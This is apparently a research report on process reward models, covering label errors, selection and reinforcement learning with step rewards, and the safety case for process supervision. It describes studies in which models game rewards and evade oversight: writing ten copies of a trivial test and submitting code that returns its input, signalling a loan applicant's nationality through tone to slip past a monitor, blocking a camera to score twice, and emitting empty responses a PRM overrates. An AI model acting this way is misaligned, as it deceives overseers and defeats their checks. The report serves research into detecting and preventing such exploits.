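An oversight model does not always inherit all of its labeller's errors. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found that a strong model fine-tuned on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than the weaker model. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation.

Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of small models on 15 language tasks. The strong students averaged 75.1% before training, and their weak supervisors averaged 79.2%. The students reached 82.5% after training on the supervisors' labels, compared with 86.3% after training on true labels. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but the student could answer when trained on true labels, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time.

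Students gained more when their errors differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but controlling for the difference in accuracy weakened it to −0.35.

A student may outperform its teacher because it can correct a wrong label if it sees enough similar examples with correct labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) takes this explanation from earlier work by Lang and colleagues. As with self-revision, this corrects scattered label errors but not systematic ones. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove for simple models that a student can also outperform its teacher through better regularisation, or by learning easy features from the teacher and combining them with harder features from its own pre-training.

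Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, state the condition exactly for a simple kind of student, one that fits the labels by least squares using a fixed set of features. They split the labeller's error into a part that those features can express and a part that they can't. The student inherits the first in full and filters out the second:

student's error = expressible part of the labeller's error + part of the truth that the student can't express.

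The student is therefore more accurate than its labeller when the label error it filters out is larger than the part of the truth it misses. In one example, the labels have an average squared error of 5 in two cases, which differ only in whether the student can express the larger component of that error. The student's own error is 6 when it can and 3 when it can't. A developer can't tell from the labeller's accuracy alone which case applies.

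The theorem doesn't cover fine-tuning a whole language model, but it suggests why PRMs are at risk of inheriting their labeller's errors. A large model can represent features such as how hard a problem looks and which errors a completer tends to correct.

The length of training also matters. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that, for small image networks with plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise advises against training for too long and recommends a well-calibrated weak model. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that confidently wrong labels do the most damage when the student moves to unfamiliar data, and trains a separate model to select which weak labels to use.

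The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) outscores the judge that filtered its labels, but the same base model trained on Math-Shepherd labels misses almost every error on hard problems. Because both PRMs started from the same base model, the difference came from the training data.

A developer can't tell which outcome to expect from agreement between labellers. Li and Cai point out that if every labeller makes the same error, the labels look just as they would if that error were part of the truth. The developer needs some trusted labels to tell the two cases apart, but not necessarily many in Li and Cai's setting. Choosing how much weight to give each of m labellers involves at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student is.

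## What inherited errors do when the oversight model selects answers or trains a model

Benchmarks use test solutions chosen without regard to the PRM's scores, so a PRM that misjudges one solution in a hundred looks excellent. In practice, developers keep the highest-scoring solution from a batch or train a model until its solutions score highly, and both procedures favor solutions that the PRM overrates.

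Suppose 60% of a generator's solutions are sound, and the PRM scores them 0.90. Another 39% are wrong in ordinary ways and score 0.20. The other 1% are wrong because of a flaw that the PRM's labeller always missed, and they score 0.95. A developer samples N solutions and keeps the one with the highest score.

| N | Chance that the overrated flaw appears | Chance that the chosen solution is right |
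|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% |
| 4 | 4% | 94% |
| 8 | 8% | 92% |
| 64 | 47% | 53% |
| 256 | 92% | 8% |

As the batch grows, accuracy rises at first because the batch is more likely to contain a sound solution. Accuracy then falls because the batch is also more likely to contain a solution with the flaw, which the oversight model selects whenever one is present.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues found that their model of the first fatal error, when trained on outcome labels alone, became less accurate as it chose from more solutions. It chose a correct answer 47.0% of the time from 8 solutions to each MATH problem and 38.2% of the time from 128, although the larger batches contained a correct answer more often (90.2% against 73.8%). When they also trained it on the positions of the errors, its accuracy rose with batch size, from 53.0% to 56.6%. The accuracy of an ordinary ORM, also trained on outcome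 labels, fell less steeply, from 51.6% to 49.2%.

### Picking answers and finding errors

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team used both tasks to test the PRMs from their comparison of label sources. For selection, each PRM chose one of eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the team averaged the share of correct answers over seven benchmarks.

| Source of labels | Right answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
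|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| 72B judge | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| No PRM, majority vote | 66.2% | – |

The PRMs' ranking at picking answers was the exact reverse of their ranking at finding errors, but I would not rely on that order.

 

Two-thirds of the one-point gap between rollout and human labels comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math, and the human-labelled PRM was slightly ahead on OlympiadBench. None of the three PRMs beat a majority vote. The evidence is stronger that a 16-point difference in how well the PRMs located errors made almost no difference to how well they selected answers.

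The same is true of the team's largest models. A 72-billion-parameter ORM chose right answers 68.9% of the time and the PRM of the same size 69.3%, although the ORM scored 38.9 on ProcessBench and the PRM 78.3. With 64 solutions to choose from, on a slightly different set of benchmarks, the ORM beat the PRM by 60.5% to 59.2%.

A test that checks only final answers can even penalise a PRM for finding errors. Suppose that two of eight attempts at Ana's problem are like solution B (12, 7, 13), which reaches the right answer through two errors, and six are like solution A (12, 7, 12). A perfect detector of wrong steps gives all eight a low score, so it chooses arbitrarily and picks a right answer a quarter of the time. A PRM that scores only the final answer picks one like B every time. The test ranks the second PRM far above the first, although an overseer who wants sound reasoning should reject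 all eight. Such cases are common on olympiad problems.

### Combining step scores

To rank whole solutions, a developer must combine each solution's step scores into one, and the right method depends on what the scores mean. The product, which Lightman and colleagues used, suits scores that measure correctness. With the earlier scores of 0.98, 0.10 and 0.50 for Ana's three steps, the product and the minimum both reflect the false subtraction, but the last score does not. Unlike the minimum, the product penalises length, since fifty steps scored 0.98 give a product of 0.36, while ten give 0.82.

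Multiplying values across steps counts the same doubt several times, because each value already estimates the chance that the solution will end correctly. Suppose two sound solutions to a hard problem each have a value of 0.5 after every step until the last, which reaches the right answer and has a value of 1. If one has two earlier steps and the other has five, their products are 0.25 and 0.03. The last value is correctly 1 for both. This explains why Zhang and colleagues got better results with the last score when a PRM had been trained on rollouts.

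Zhang and colleagues' results for other teams' PRMs are less consistent. For three open PRMs trained on rollout labels, the product of the step scores did as well as the last score or better, by 1.8 points in one case. Those PRMs may have learned a mixture of value and correctness. Using only the last score also turns the PRM into an ORM, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is not what a PRM is for.

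### Rewards a model can collect without solving the problem

Reinforcement learning searches harder than best-of-N selection, because each update makes high-scoring text more common in the next batch. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each step by e^(r/β), where r is the step's reward, and then rescales. Suppose a flawed step starts at 1% with a reward of 0.95, while the sound alternative starts at 99% with a reward of 0.90. The flawed step's probability rises to 2.7% with β = 0.05 and to 60% with β = 0.01.

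Step rewards add a further problem, which *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) traces to the usual way of assigning credit. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of all rewards from that step onwards. Suppose a model writes three sensible remarks about a problem and then makes a mistake in solving it.

| | Remark 1 | Remark 2 | Remark 3 | Attempted solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
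| PRM score | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| Credit from the sum | +1.9 | +1.1 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Credit from the minimum | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When the reward is the sum of the steps' correctness scores, training makes the remarks more likely and the attempt less likely. This sum can keep growing as steps are added, so ten remarks with no attempt would earn 8 points. Exact advantages don't have this weakness because they add up to the outcome minus the starting value, however many steps there are.

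Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum, which is also a common way to rank finished solutions. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. To implement this, they multiply each reward r by the weight

e^(−r/T) / Σ e^(−r/T), with T = 0.1,

where the sum runs over all steps, and leave the rest of the algorithm alone. Nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, so the usual sum now returns roughly the minimum. Extra remarks no longer earn anything.

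They tested the method, PURE, on three Qwen2.5 models with about 8,000 MATH problems. The PRM had learned from the human labels in PRM800K, so these experiments concern how a PRM is used, not errors from derived labels. With summed rewards, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 its average on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 to about 30. With the minimum instead of the sum, the model averaged 49.3 using the PRM alone, compared with 48.3 using only final-answer checks. It also matched the answer-checked model's accuracy on MATH problems with about 30% as many training steps.

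Using the minimum delayed the exploitation of the PRM but didn't stop it. Around training step 270, the PRM's rewards kept rising while real accuracy fell sharply, and something similar happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone. The model had begun giving very short responses that contained no solution. The minimum can't prevent this, because a single remark with no attempt at the problem scores 0.8 in the example above, higher than an honest attempt that contains a mistake. Cheng and colleagues blame the PRM's design, because it scores each step without information about whether more steps follow.

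Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3, five points above answer checks alone. Without AMC23, a small contest set, the lead is under one point. But the combination was also the best on the other two models, by 2.7 and 3.8 points, so the benefit is probably real.

### DeepSeek's verdict and what followed

DeepSeek's developers tried PRMs early in the work on R1, an open reasoning model released in January 2025, but abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, lists their reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A model-based process reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the trained model learns to score well without doing the task, and the reward model needs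 a pipeline for retraining.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded reasoning with fixed rules, such as comparing the answer with a key. They report that R1-Zero, which learned from these rewards alone, solved 77.9% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. They warn that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. For tasks with no reliable check, such as writing, they limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

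Cheng and colleagues agree with the word "inevitably" for training on a PRM alone, but their mixed runs show that it is too strong once some answers are checked. PRIME goes further by continually updating its PRM, so if the generator finds text that the PRM overrates and the answers are wrong, the next update lowers those scores. Retraining, which DeepSeek counted as a drawback, is then a safeguard, but it can't correct the score of a flaw in a solution that reaches the right answer.

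CAPO keeps the outcome dominant by setting the 2 points for a right answer above the penalty for a wrong step. Xie, Shi and colleagues varied that penalty on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and got these averages over six benchmarks:

| Penalty for a wrong step | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 28.8% | 29.4% | 28.5% | 27.4% |

With a penalty of 2, a wrong step in a solution with a right answer earns 0, the same as a sound step in a failed solution. With a penalty of 5, the wrong step earns −3, so the model earns more by writing safe steps that make no progress. Xie, Shi and colleagues observed this when the penalty dominated. Responses grew longer and the reward per token rose, while accuracy fell. The differences in the table are small but consistent with this explanation.

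The strongest challenge to DeepSeek's verdict comes from Zhang, Shan and colleagues. Their model of the first fatal error, the conditional reward model (CRM), learned from Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. It rewards step t with log(1 − h_t), where h_t is the predicted probability of such an error at that step. This reward is never positive, so extra steps can't raise the total, and the total is the logarithm of the predicted chance of a right answer. These are the averages over six mathematics benchmarks after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

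| Step rewards | Without answer checks | With answer checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.7% |
| Ordinary PRM, same labels | 36.9% | – |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| PRIME | – | 44.5% |
| CRM | 48.5% | 49.7% |

With the ordinary PRM, rewards rose while accuracy fell, and the output became long and repetitive. CRM trained stably on the same noisy labels and outperformed training with answer checks, though it used none during reinforcement learning. About two-thirds of that lead comes from two AIME contests with 30 problems each, so its size is uncertain. CRM's formula does not penalise stopping early, so its stability depends on the PRM detecting a missing answer. PURE also looked stable for 200 steps before it failed.

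### Whether false positives do more harm than false negatives

Agrawal and colleagues argue that developers should worry mainly about wrong work that a PRM accepts. Let p be the share of sound solutions, a the share of wrong solutions that the PRM accepts, and b the share of sound ones that it rejects. If the developer draws more and more samples and picks an accepted one at random, the chance that it is sound approaches

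p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a).

When b = 0, this limit is below 1 for any positive a, so false positives set a ceiling that more samples cannot raise. When a = 0, the limit is 1 for any b below 1, so false negatives only increase the number of samples needed. These two results are the paper's asymmetry theorem.

The asymmetry weakens when a PRM makes both kinds of error, as real PRMs do. Dividing the formula through by 1 − b shows that the ceiling depends only on p and the ratio a/(1 − b). If p is 0.2 and a is 0.1, the ceiling is 71% when b is 0 and 56% when b is 0.5. Rejecting half of the sound solutions therefore lowers the ceiling as much as doubling the false-positive rate. Reducing false positives should still take priority when both rates are low, because cutting a from 10% to 5% halves the ratio, while the same cut in b lowers the ratio by only about 5%.

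PRISM, the paper's own method, reduced false positives on PRMBench, but it also lowered the share of right steps accepted from 95.4% to 87.3%. The ratio a/(1 − b) therefore improved, from 0.73 to 0.54, but by less than the false-positive rate did. The extra rejections add up over a solution. If errors are independent, a sound ten-step solution passes every check 62% of the time with the original PRM and 26% of the time with PRISM.

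On ProcessBench, the gains and losses roughly cancelled. On its OlympiadBench problems, for example, PRISM located 58.5% of errors instead of 54.6%, but passed 72.6% of sound solutions instead of 85.5%, and its F1 fell from 66.7 to 64.8. Agrawal and colleagues still report that PRISM improved best-of-N selection and beam search on both mathematics and code. In reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using PRISM instead of the original PRM raised accuracy from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K and from 14.2% to 15.8% on MATH-500, but lowered it slightly on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

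The theorem also assumes that some sound solution to the problem will eventually pass. A PRM that has learned to reject an unfamiliar but valid approach will reject it in every sample, and if no other approach works, more samples won't help. Training on rollout labels from a weak completer causes this kind of error. In reinforcement learning, the model may then stop using the approach. However, the training failures described above all involved overrated text. Optimisation pushes the model towards false positives, with no similar pressure towards false negatives.

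### Repeated rounds

A developer can repeat the cycle, using the trained model both to write the next solutions and as the completer that labels them. The ratio a/(1 − b) roughly estimates the factor by which the odds of a particular flaw change each round. Suppose the PRM accepts 90% of solutions with the flaw and 60% of sound ones, and each new model reproduces the mixture it was trained on. The odds of the flaw then grow by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 per round. A flaw that starts in 1% of solutions reaches 7% after five rounds, 37% after ten and 97% after twenty.

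If an answer check also removes half of the flawed solutions, the factor drops to 0.75 and the flaw dies out. If the flaw usually leads to the right answer and the check removes only a tenth of the flawed solutions, the factor is 1.35 and the flaw still spreads. With answer checks, a growing share of the remaining flaws should therefore be ones that the answer doesn't reveal.

Relabelling also changes the factor. As the completer improves, rollout labels should include more false positives and fewer false negatives, so whether the ratio improves depends on which change is larger.

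Each available experiment covers part of this cycle. Xie, Xu and colleagues improved their PRM by revising labels, but the solutions stayed the same, so no generator could exploit the PRM. PRIME updates both models and trained successfully, with fresh answer checks in every round. DeepSeek's developers tried to improve the generator through repeated tree search guided by a value model. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, they gave up partly because the value model was too hard to train, so the improvement stalled.

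Errors can also spread quickly. In one run where Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer check accepted. The first appeared at step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365. Giving no reward to solutions caught by a repetition detector helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed. Cheng and colleagues kept the PRM fixed during this run, and they leave alternating updates of the PRM and the generator to future work. None of these experiments compared the step labels with human ones after each round, so they don't establish whether label errors grow or level off when a model supplies the labels for its own overseer.

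## Whether outcome-derived step labels keep the safety case for process supervision

A PRM that reproduced its labels perfectly could still reward behaviour its developers don't want if the labels record the wrong thing. Many researchers favour process supervision (feedback on steps instead of results) partly because they expect it to be safer. But their argument concerned overseers who judge the steps directly, and it may not apply to labels that a program computes from results.

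### The original argument

Writing for the research organisation Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) make the safety case for process supervision in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They contrast systems built from steps that people understand and supervise with systems that developers tune end to end for good results. An AI business adviser tuned end to end for returns learns to recommend whatever looks good in hindsight, while one built from supervised steps learns to recommend what a careful human supervisor would approve beforehand.

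They prefer process supervision for two reasons. It can work where nobody can measure the outcome in time, as with policies whose effects take decades. It also gives the system no outcome measure to game. Developers can't specify everything they care about, so they reward a proxy. If a capable system can raise the proxy more easily by corrupting a sensor than by doing the job, it will eventually corrupt the sensor.

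Converted labels lose the first advantage because a developer can't compute them without an outcome. A PRM trained on mathematics might still be useful for judging policy advice, but existing PRMs have been much weaker even on science and logic problems.

Lightman and colleagues also make the second argument, calling process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. They report a negative "alignment tax" (the performance a developer gives up for safety), since their PRM chose more right answers than their ORM. But they never trained a generator against either model, so their experiments support the claim about performance but don't test the one about safety.

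### MONA: rewarding foresight instead of results

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the safety argument into a training method and tested it. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps.

Where ordinary reinforcement learning credits step t with its own reward, r(t), plus all later ones, MONA credits it only with

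r(t) + approval(t),

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what follows. The model can still learn long plans, but only plans whose early steps make sense to the overseer. It gains nothing by preparing a later exploit unless the preparation itself earns approval.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. It received less measured reward but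 did better on held-out tests.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then used only the summary to decide on the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct label 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

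The ordinary version beat that limit without triggering the monitor. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, so the tone signalled nationality when the decision was made. When the researchers swapped the nationalities but kept the labels, the ordinary version's reward fell sharply, while the MONA version's stayed near 0.4. The ordinary version also hid nationality in a run that accidentally rewarded mentioning it, so the monitor didn't cause the concealment.

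The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that ordinary training led to the exploit in 91.5% of cases, while MONA led to the intended behaviour in 99.9%. MONA also removed the exploit from an agent that initially used it every time, so it does more than steer exploration away from exploits.

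Farquhar and colleagues designed all three settings to contain an exploit, and two of the settings have only two steps. Their experiments therefore show that the mechanism works, but not how often such exploits arise in ordinary training.

### The argument against converted labels

The case against converted labels has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that earns reward for outcomes can gain by routes its overseers would reject.
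2. Supervising steps removes that gain if overseers judge each step on its merits, without looking at where it led.
3. Converted labels depend on where steps led.
4. Converted labels therefore bring back the incentive to take routes that overseers would reject.

Farquhar and colleagues accept much of this. They say that approval should not depend on observed consequences, which they say rules out Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, among other methods. They also tested something very close to rollout labels in the loan task, replacing the approval for each summary with the result of letting a frozen model make the decision. The exploit returned even though the optimisation was still myopic. The frozen model reacted to the tone of the summaries, so summaries that hinted at nationality led to correct decisions more often and earned more approval.

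The same would happen with the programming tests. Suppose a completer that never tries to cheat passes all the tests 60% of the time when they are varied, and 95% of the time when they are ten copies of one easy test. The rollout label is then 0.60 for the good tests and 0.95 for the bad ones.

Theory supports the same conclusion. Jia and colleagues proved that using any policy's advantages as step rewards leaves the best policy under the outcome reward unchanged. Their theorem implies, though they don't claim this, that if that policy is an exploit, it is also the best policy under exact advantage labels.

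The theorem is about totals, so it doesn't cover myopic training. Farquhar and colleagues cover part of that case in the MONA paper, where they prove that a myopic agent becomes optimal if the approval equals the value under an optimal policy. They present this as evidence that MONA can perform well. But "optimal" means optimal for the reward the developer specified. If that reward has a loophole, approval computed from it can lead a myopic agent to the loophole.

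Weaker completers offer some protection. Suppose a completer for the box task always pushes in one box and stops. Blocking the camera then earns no extra reward and wastes a few moves, so the step gets a slightly negative advantage. With myopic training, a fixed completer therefore gives no credit for preparing an exploit that it would never carry out. The protection weakens if the developer uses the newly trained model as the next completer, because that model may have learned to push in the second box.

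Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe, and leave the ranking for others to test. The right-hand column, which lists the nearest labelling method for each, is this report's addition.

| Basis for approval | Nearest labelling method |
|---|---|
| Whether the step would help the overseer finish the task | Human labels based on the overseer's own plan |
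| The overseer's prediction of how useful the step is | Human or judge labels made without the outcome |
| A stronger predictor's forecast | A PRM trained to predict outcomes |
| The result when the overseer finishes the task | Rollouts by a separate, fixed completer |
| The result when the trained model finishes it in simulation | Rollouts by the model itself |
| The real outcome | Outcome rewards, as in GRPO |

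### Outcomes that leave little to exploit

The incentive to maximise an outcome does no harm if the outcome captures everything the overseer wants. In Go, winning is the whole aim. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. Similarly, if a formal proof checker accepts a proof, every step is valid.

But being easy to check isn't enough. A program could check every loan decision against its label, but the labels didn't record the rule against using nationality. Final answers in mathematics are just as easy to check, but on olympiad problems they often come from flawed reasoning.

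The argument is therefore weak where the outcome is complete. But in those cases, a developer needs step labels mainly to speed up training, and the safety case for process supervision matters much less.

### When judging steps is not enough

As stated, the second premise is too weak. In the MONA experiments, the ordinary version received the same step rewards as the MONA version and still learned the exploits, because later rewards also counted towards earlier steps. Adding excellent human step labels to ordinary outcome rewards therefore encourages work that looks good at each step and also reaches a high score by any undetected route. The safety case requires judging each step independently and preventing later rewards from counting towards earlier steps.

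Even with both, problems remain. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Byrnes (2023) objects to a closely related scheme on the grounds that each visible step is itself the outcome of a hidden process. An AI might think for an hour in a way nobody can read and then print one proposal. Training the AI on whether the proposal is approved rewards whatever thinking produced it, including thinking about how to persuade the auditor. Byrnes expects explanations to turn into manipulation and eventually disinformation where auditors can't check a claim.

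Byrnes still accepts that the scheme solves the narrow problem of training that repeatedly reinforces small harmful actions nobody notices. It does not solve goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that fits the reward in training but diverges from it in new situations. An AI that predicts its auditors' judgements has to form expectations about the future, and Byrnes thinks it would probably develop preferences about the future too. Byrnes assumes here that future systems will learn much as human brains do, and warns that the prediction may not apply to language models.

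Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step, such as hard-coding the expected answer to each test, and a myopic agent could still stumble on a longer exploit whose first step happens to look good. These objections also apply to human step labels, so they weaken the case for process supervision in general without making converted labels any safer.

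### Information that the outcome lacks

When a PRM that learned from outcomes scores a new step, it is forecasting the measured outcome, even though nobody yet knows where the step leads. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same problem with an overseer who consults a prediction market about loan summaries. Traders may notice an applicant's nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer then approves the summary without knowing why it will earn that reward.

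Judges can add information that outcomes lack. If a judge labels steps without seeing the answer or any rollouts, its labels don't depend on where the steps led, and the third premise fails. Consensus filtering falls between judge labels and outcome-derived labels. If rollouts succeed after a manipulative step but the judge rejects the step, the filter discards the solution, so the PRM learns neither to reward nor to penalise the step from that example.

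The filter also depends on the judge noticing the problem, whereas MONA was designed for overseers who may miss it. Under MONA, a step earns approval only if the overseer can see why it would help. A trick that nobody recognises as one could pass the filter but would probably earn little approval under MONA.

Human judgement also comes from outcomes. An engineer distrusts a design because similar ones have failed, so a strict ban on outcome information would rule out expertise. It is more useful to ask whether the results of the system being trained affect its own reward. An overseer who learned from other cases doesn't reward a new exploit just because it worked. But if overseers repeatedly see certain odd steps precede success, they may start approving those steps, and the system's results would then affect its reward.

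PRM800K's step labels aren't strictly independent of the outcome either, because Lightman and colleagues gave labellers the correct final answer to help them catch their own misunderstandings. Labellers still had to judge the steps, so this is very different from labelling by rollout.

Hiding outcomes from overseers can also make oversight less safe. Farquhar and colleagues cite work by Liang and colleagues (2025) that gives overseers simulated consequences to review, so that flattering but bad advice is less likely to fool them. Farquhar and colleagues prefer other methods for such single-step problems, because feedback based on consequences can reward exploits that span several steps.

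### Scores that never become rewards

The conclusion is about incentives, so it applies only when the scores affect what a model learns or which of its outputs are kept. A developer can use a PRM just to show a human reader which step to check first. If nobody trains the generator on the scores or the reader's verdicts, the generator has no incentive to exploit them. The PRM may still point the reader to the wrong step, but the reader can examine the reasoning, which an automatic reward can't do.

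Using the scores to choose the best of several answers is riskier, because selecting from a large batch favours answers that the PRM scores too highly. If the developer later trains on the chosen answers, the scores act as a reward.

### What foresight costs

Avoiding outcome-based labels has drawbacks. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary training, and that it would struggle to find moves like AlphaGo's, whose value people could not foresee. In early 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of that time, where they expected developers to be able to detect and fix most exploits.

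Byrnes expects a far greater loss of capability in advanced systems, perhaps so great that they could do nothing significant. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it used to temper its steel. An auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell whether this is the most useful next question or one of a million that sound equally sensible. Because the AI isn't rewarded for the project's success, training favours the useful question only if the auditor can recognise it.

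The negative alignment tax that Lightman and colleagues found doesn't refute this. A reader can check a step in a competition problem just by reading it, and Byrnes allows that the tax may be zero or negative for systems that learn little from their own mistakes. The disagreement is about long projects, where much of the relevant knowledge comes from doing the work.

Foresight doesn't have to be perfect, though. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval in the box task, the agent needed to count rewards over more steps to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, they found a horizon long enough for the task and too short for the exploit. But they found it by measuring the exploit, which a developer who doesn't know about the exploit can't do.

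Heath replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. Two small classifiers predicted the chances of intended behaviour and of the exploit, and the reward was the difference between these predictions. In the best run, the agent never used the exploit, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to cheat. The classifiers also needed examples in which someone had already distinguished the exploit from the intended behaviour.
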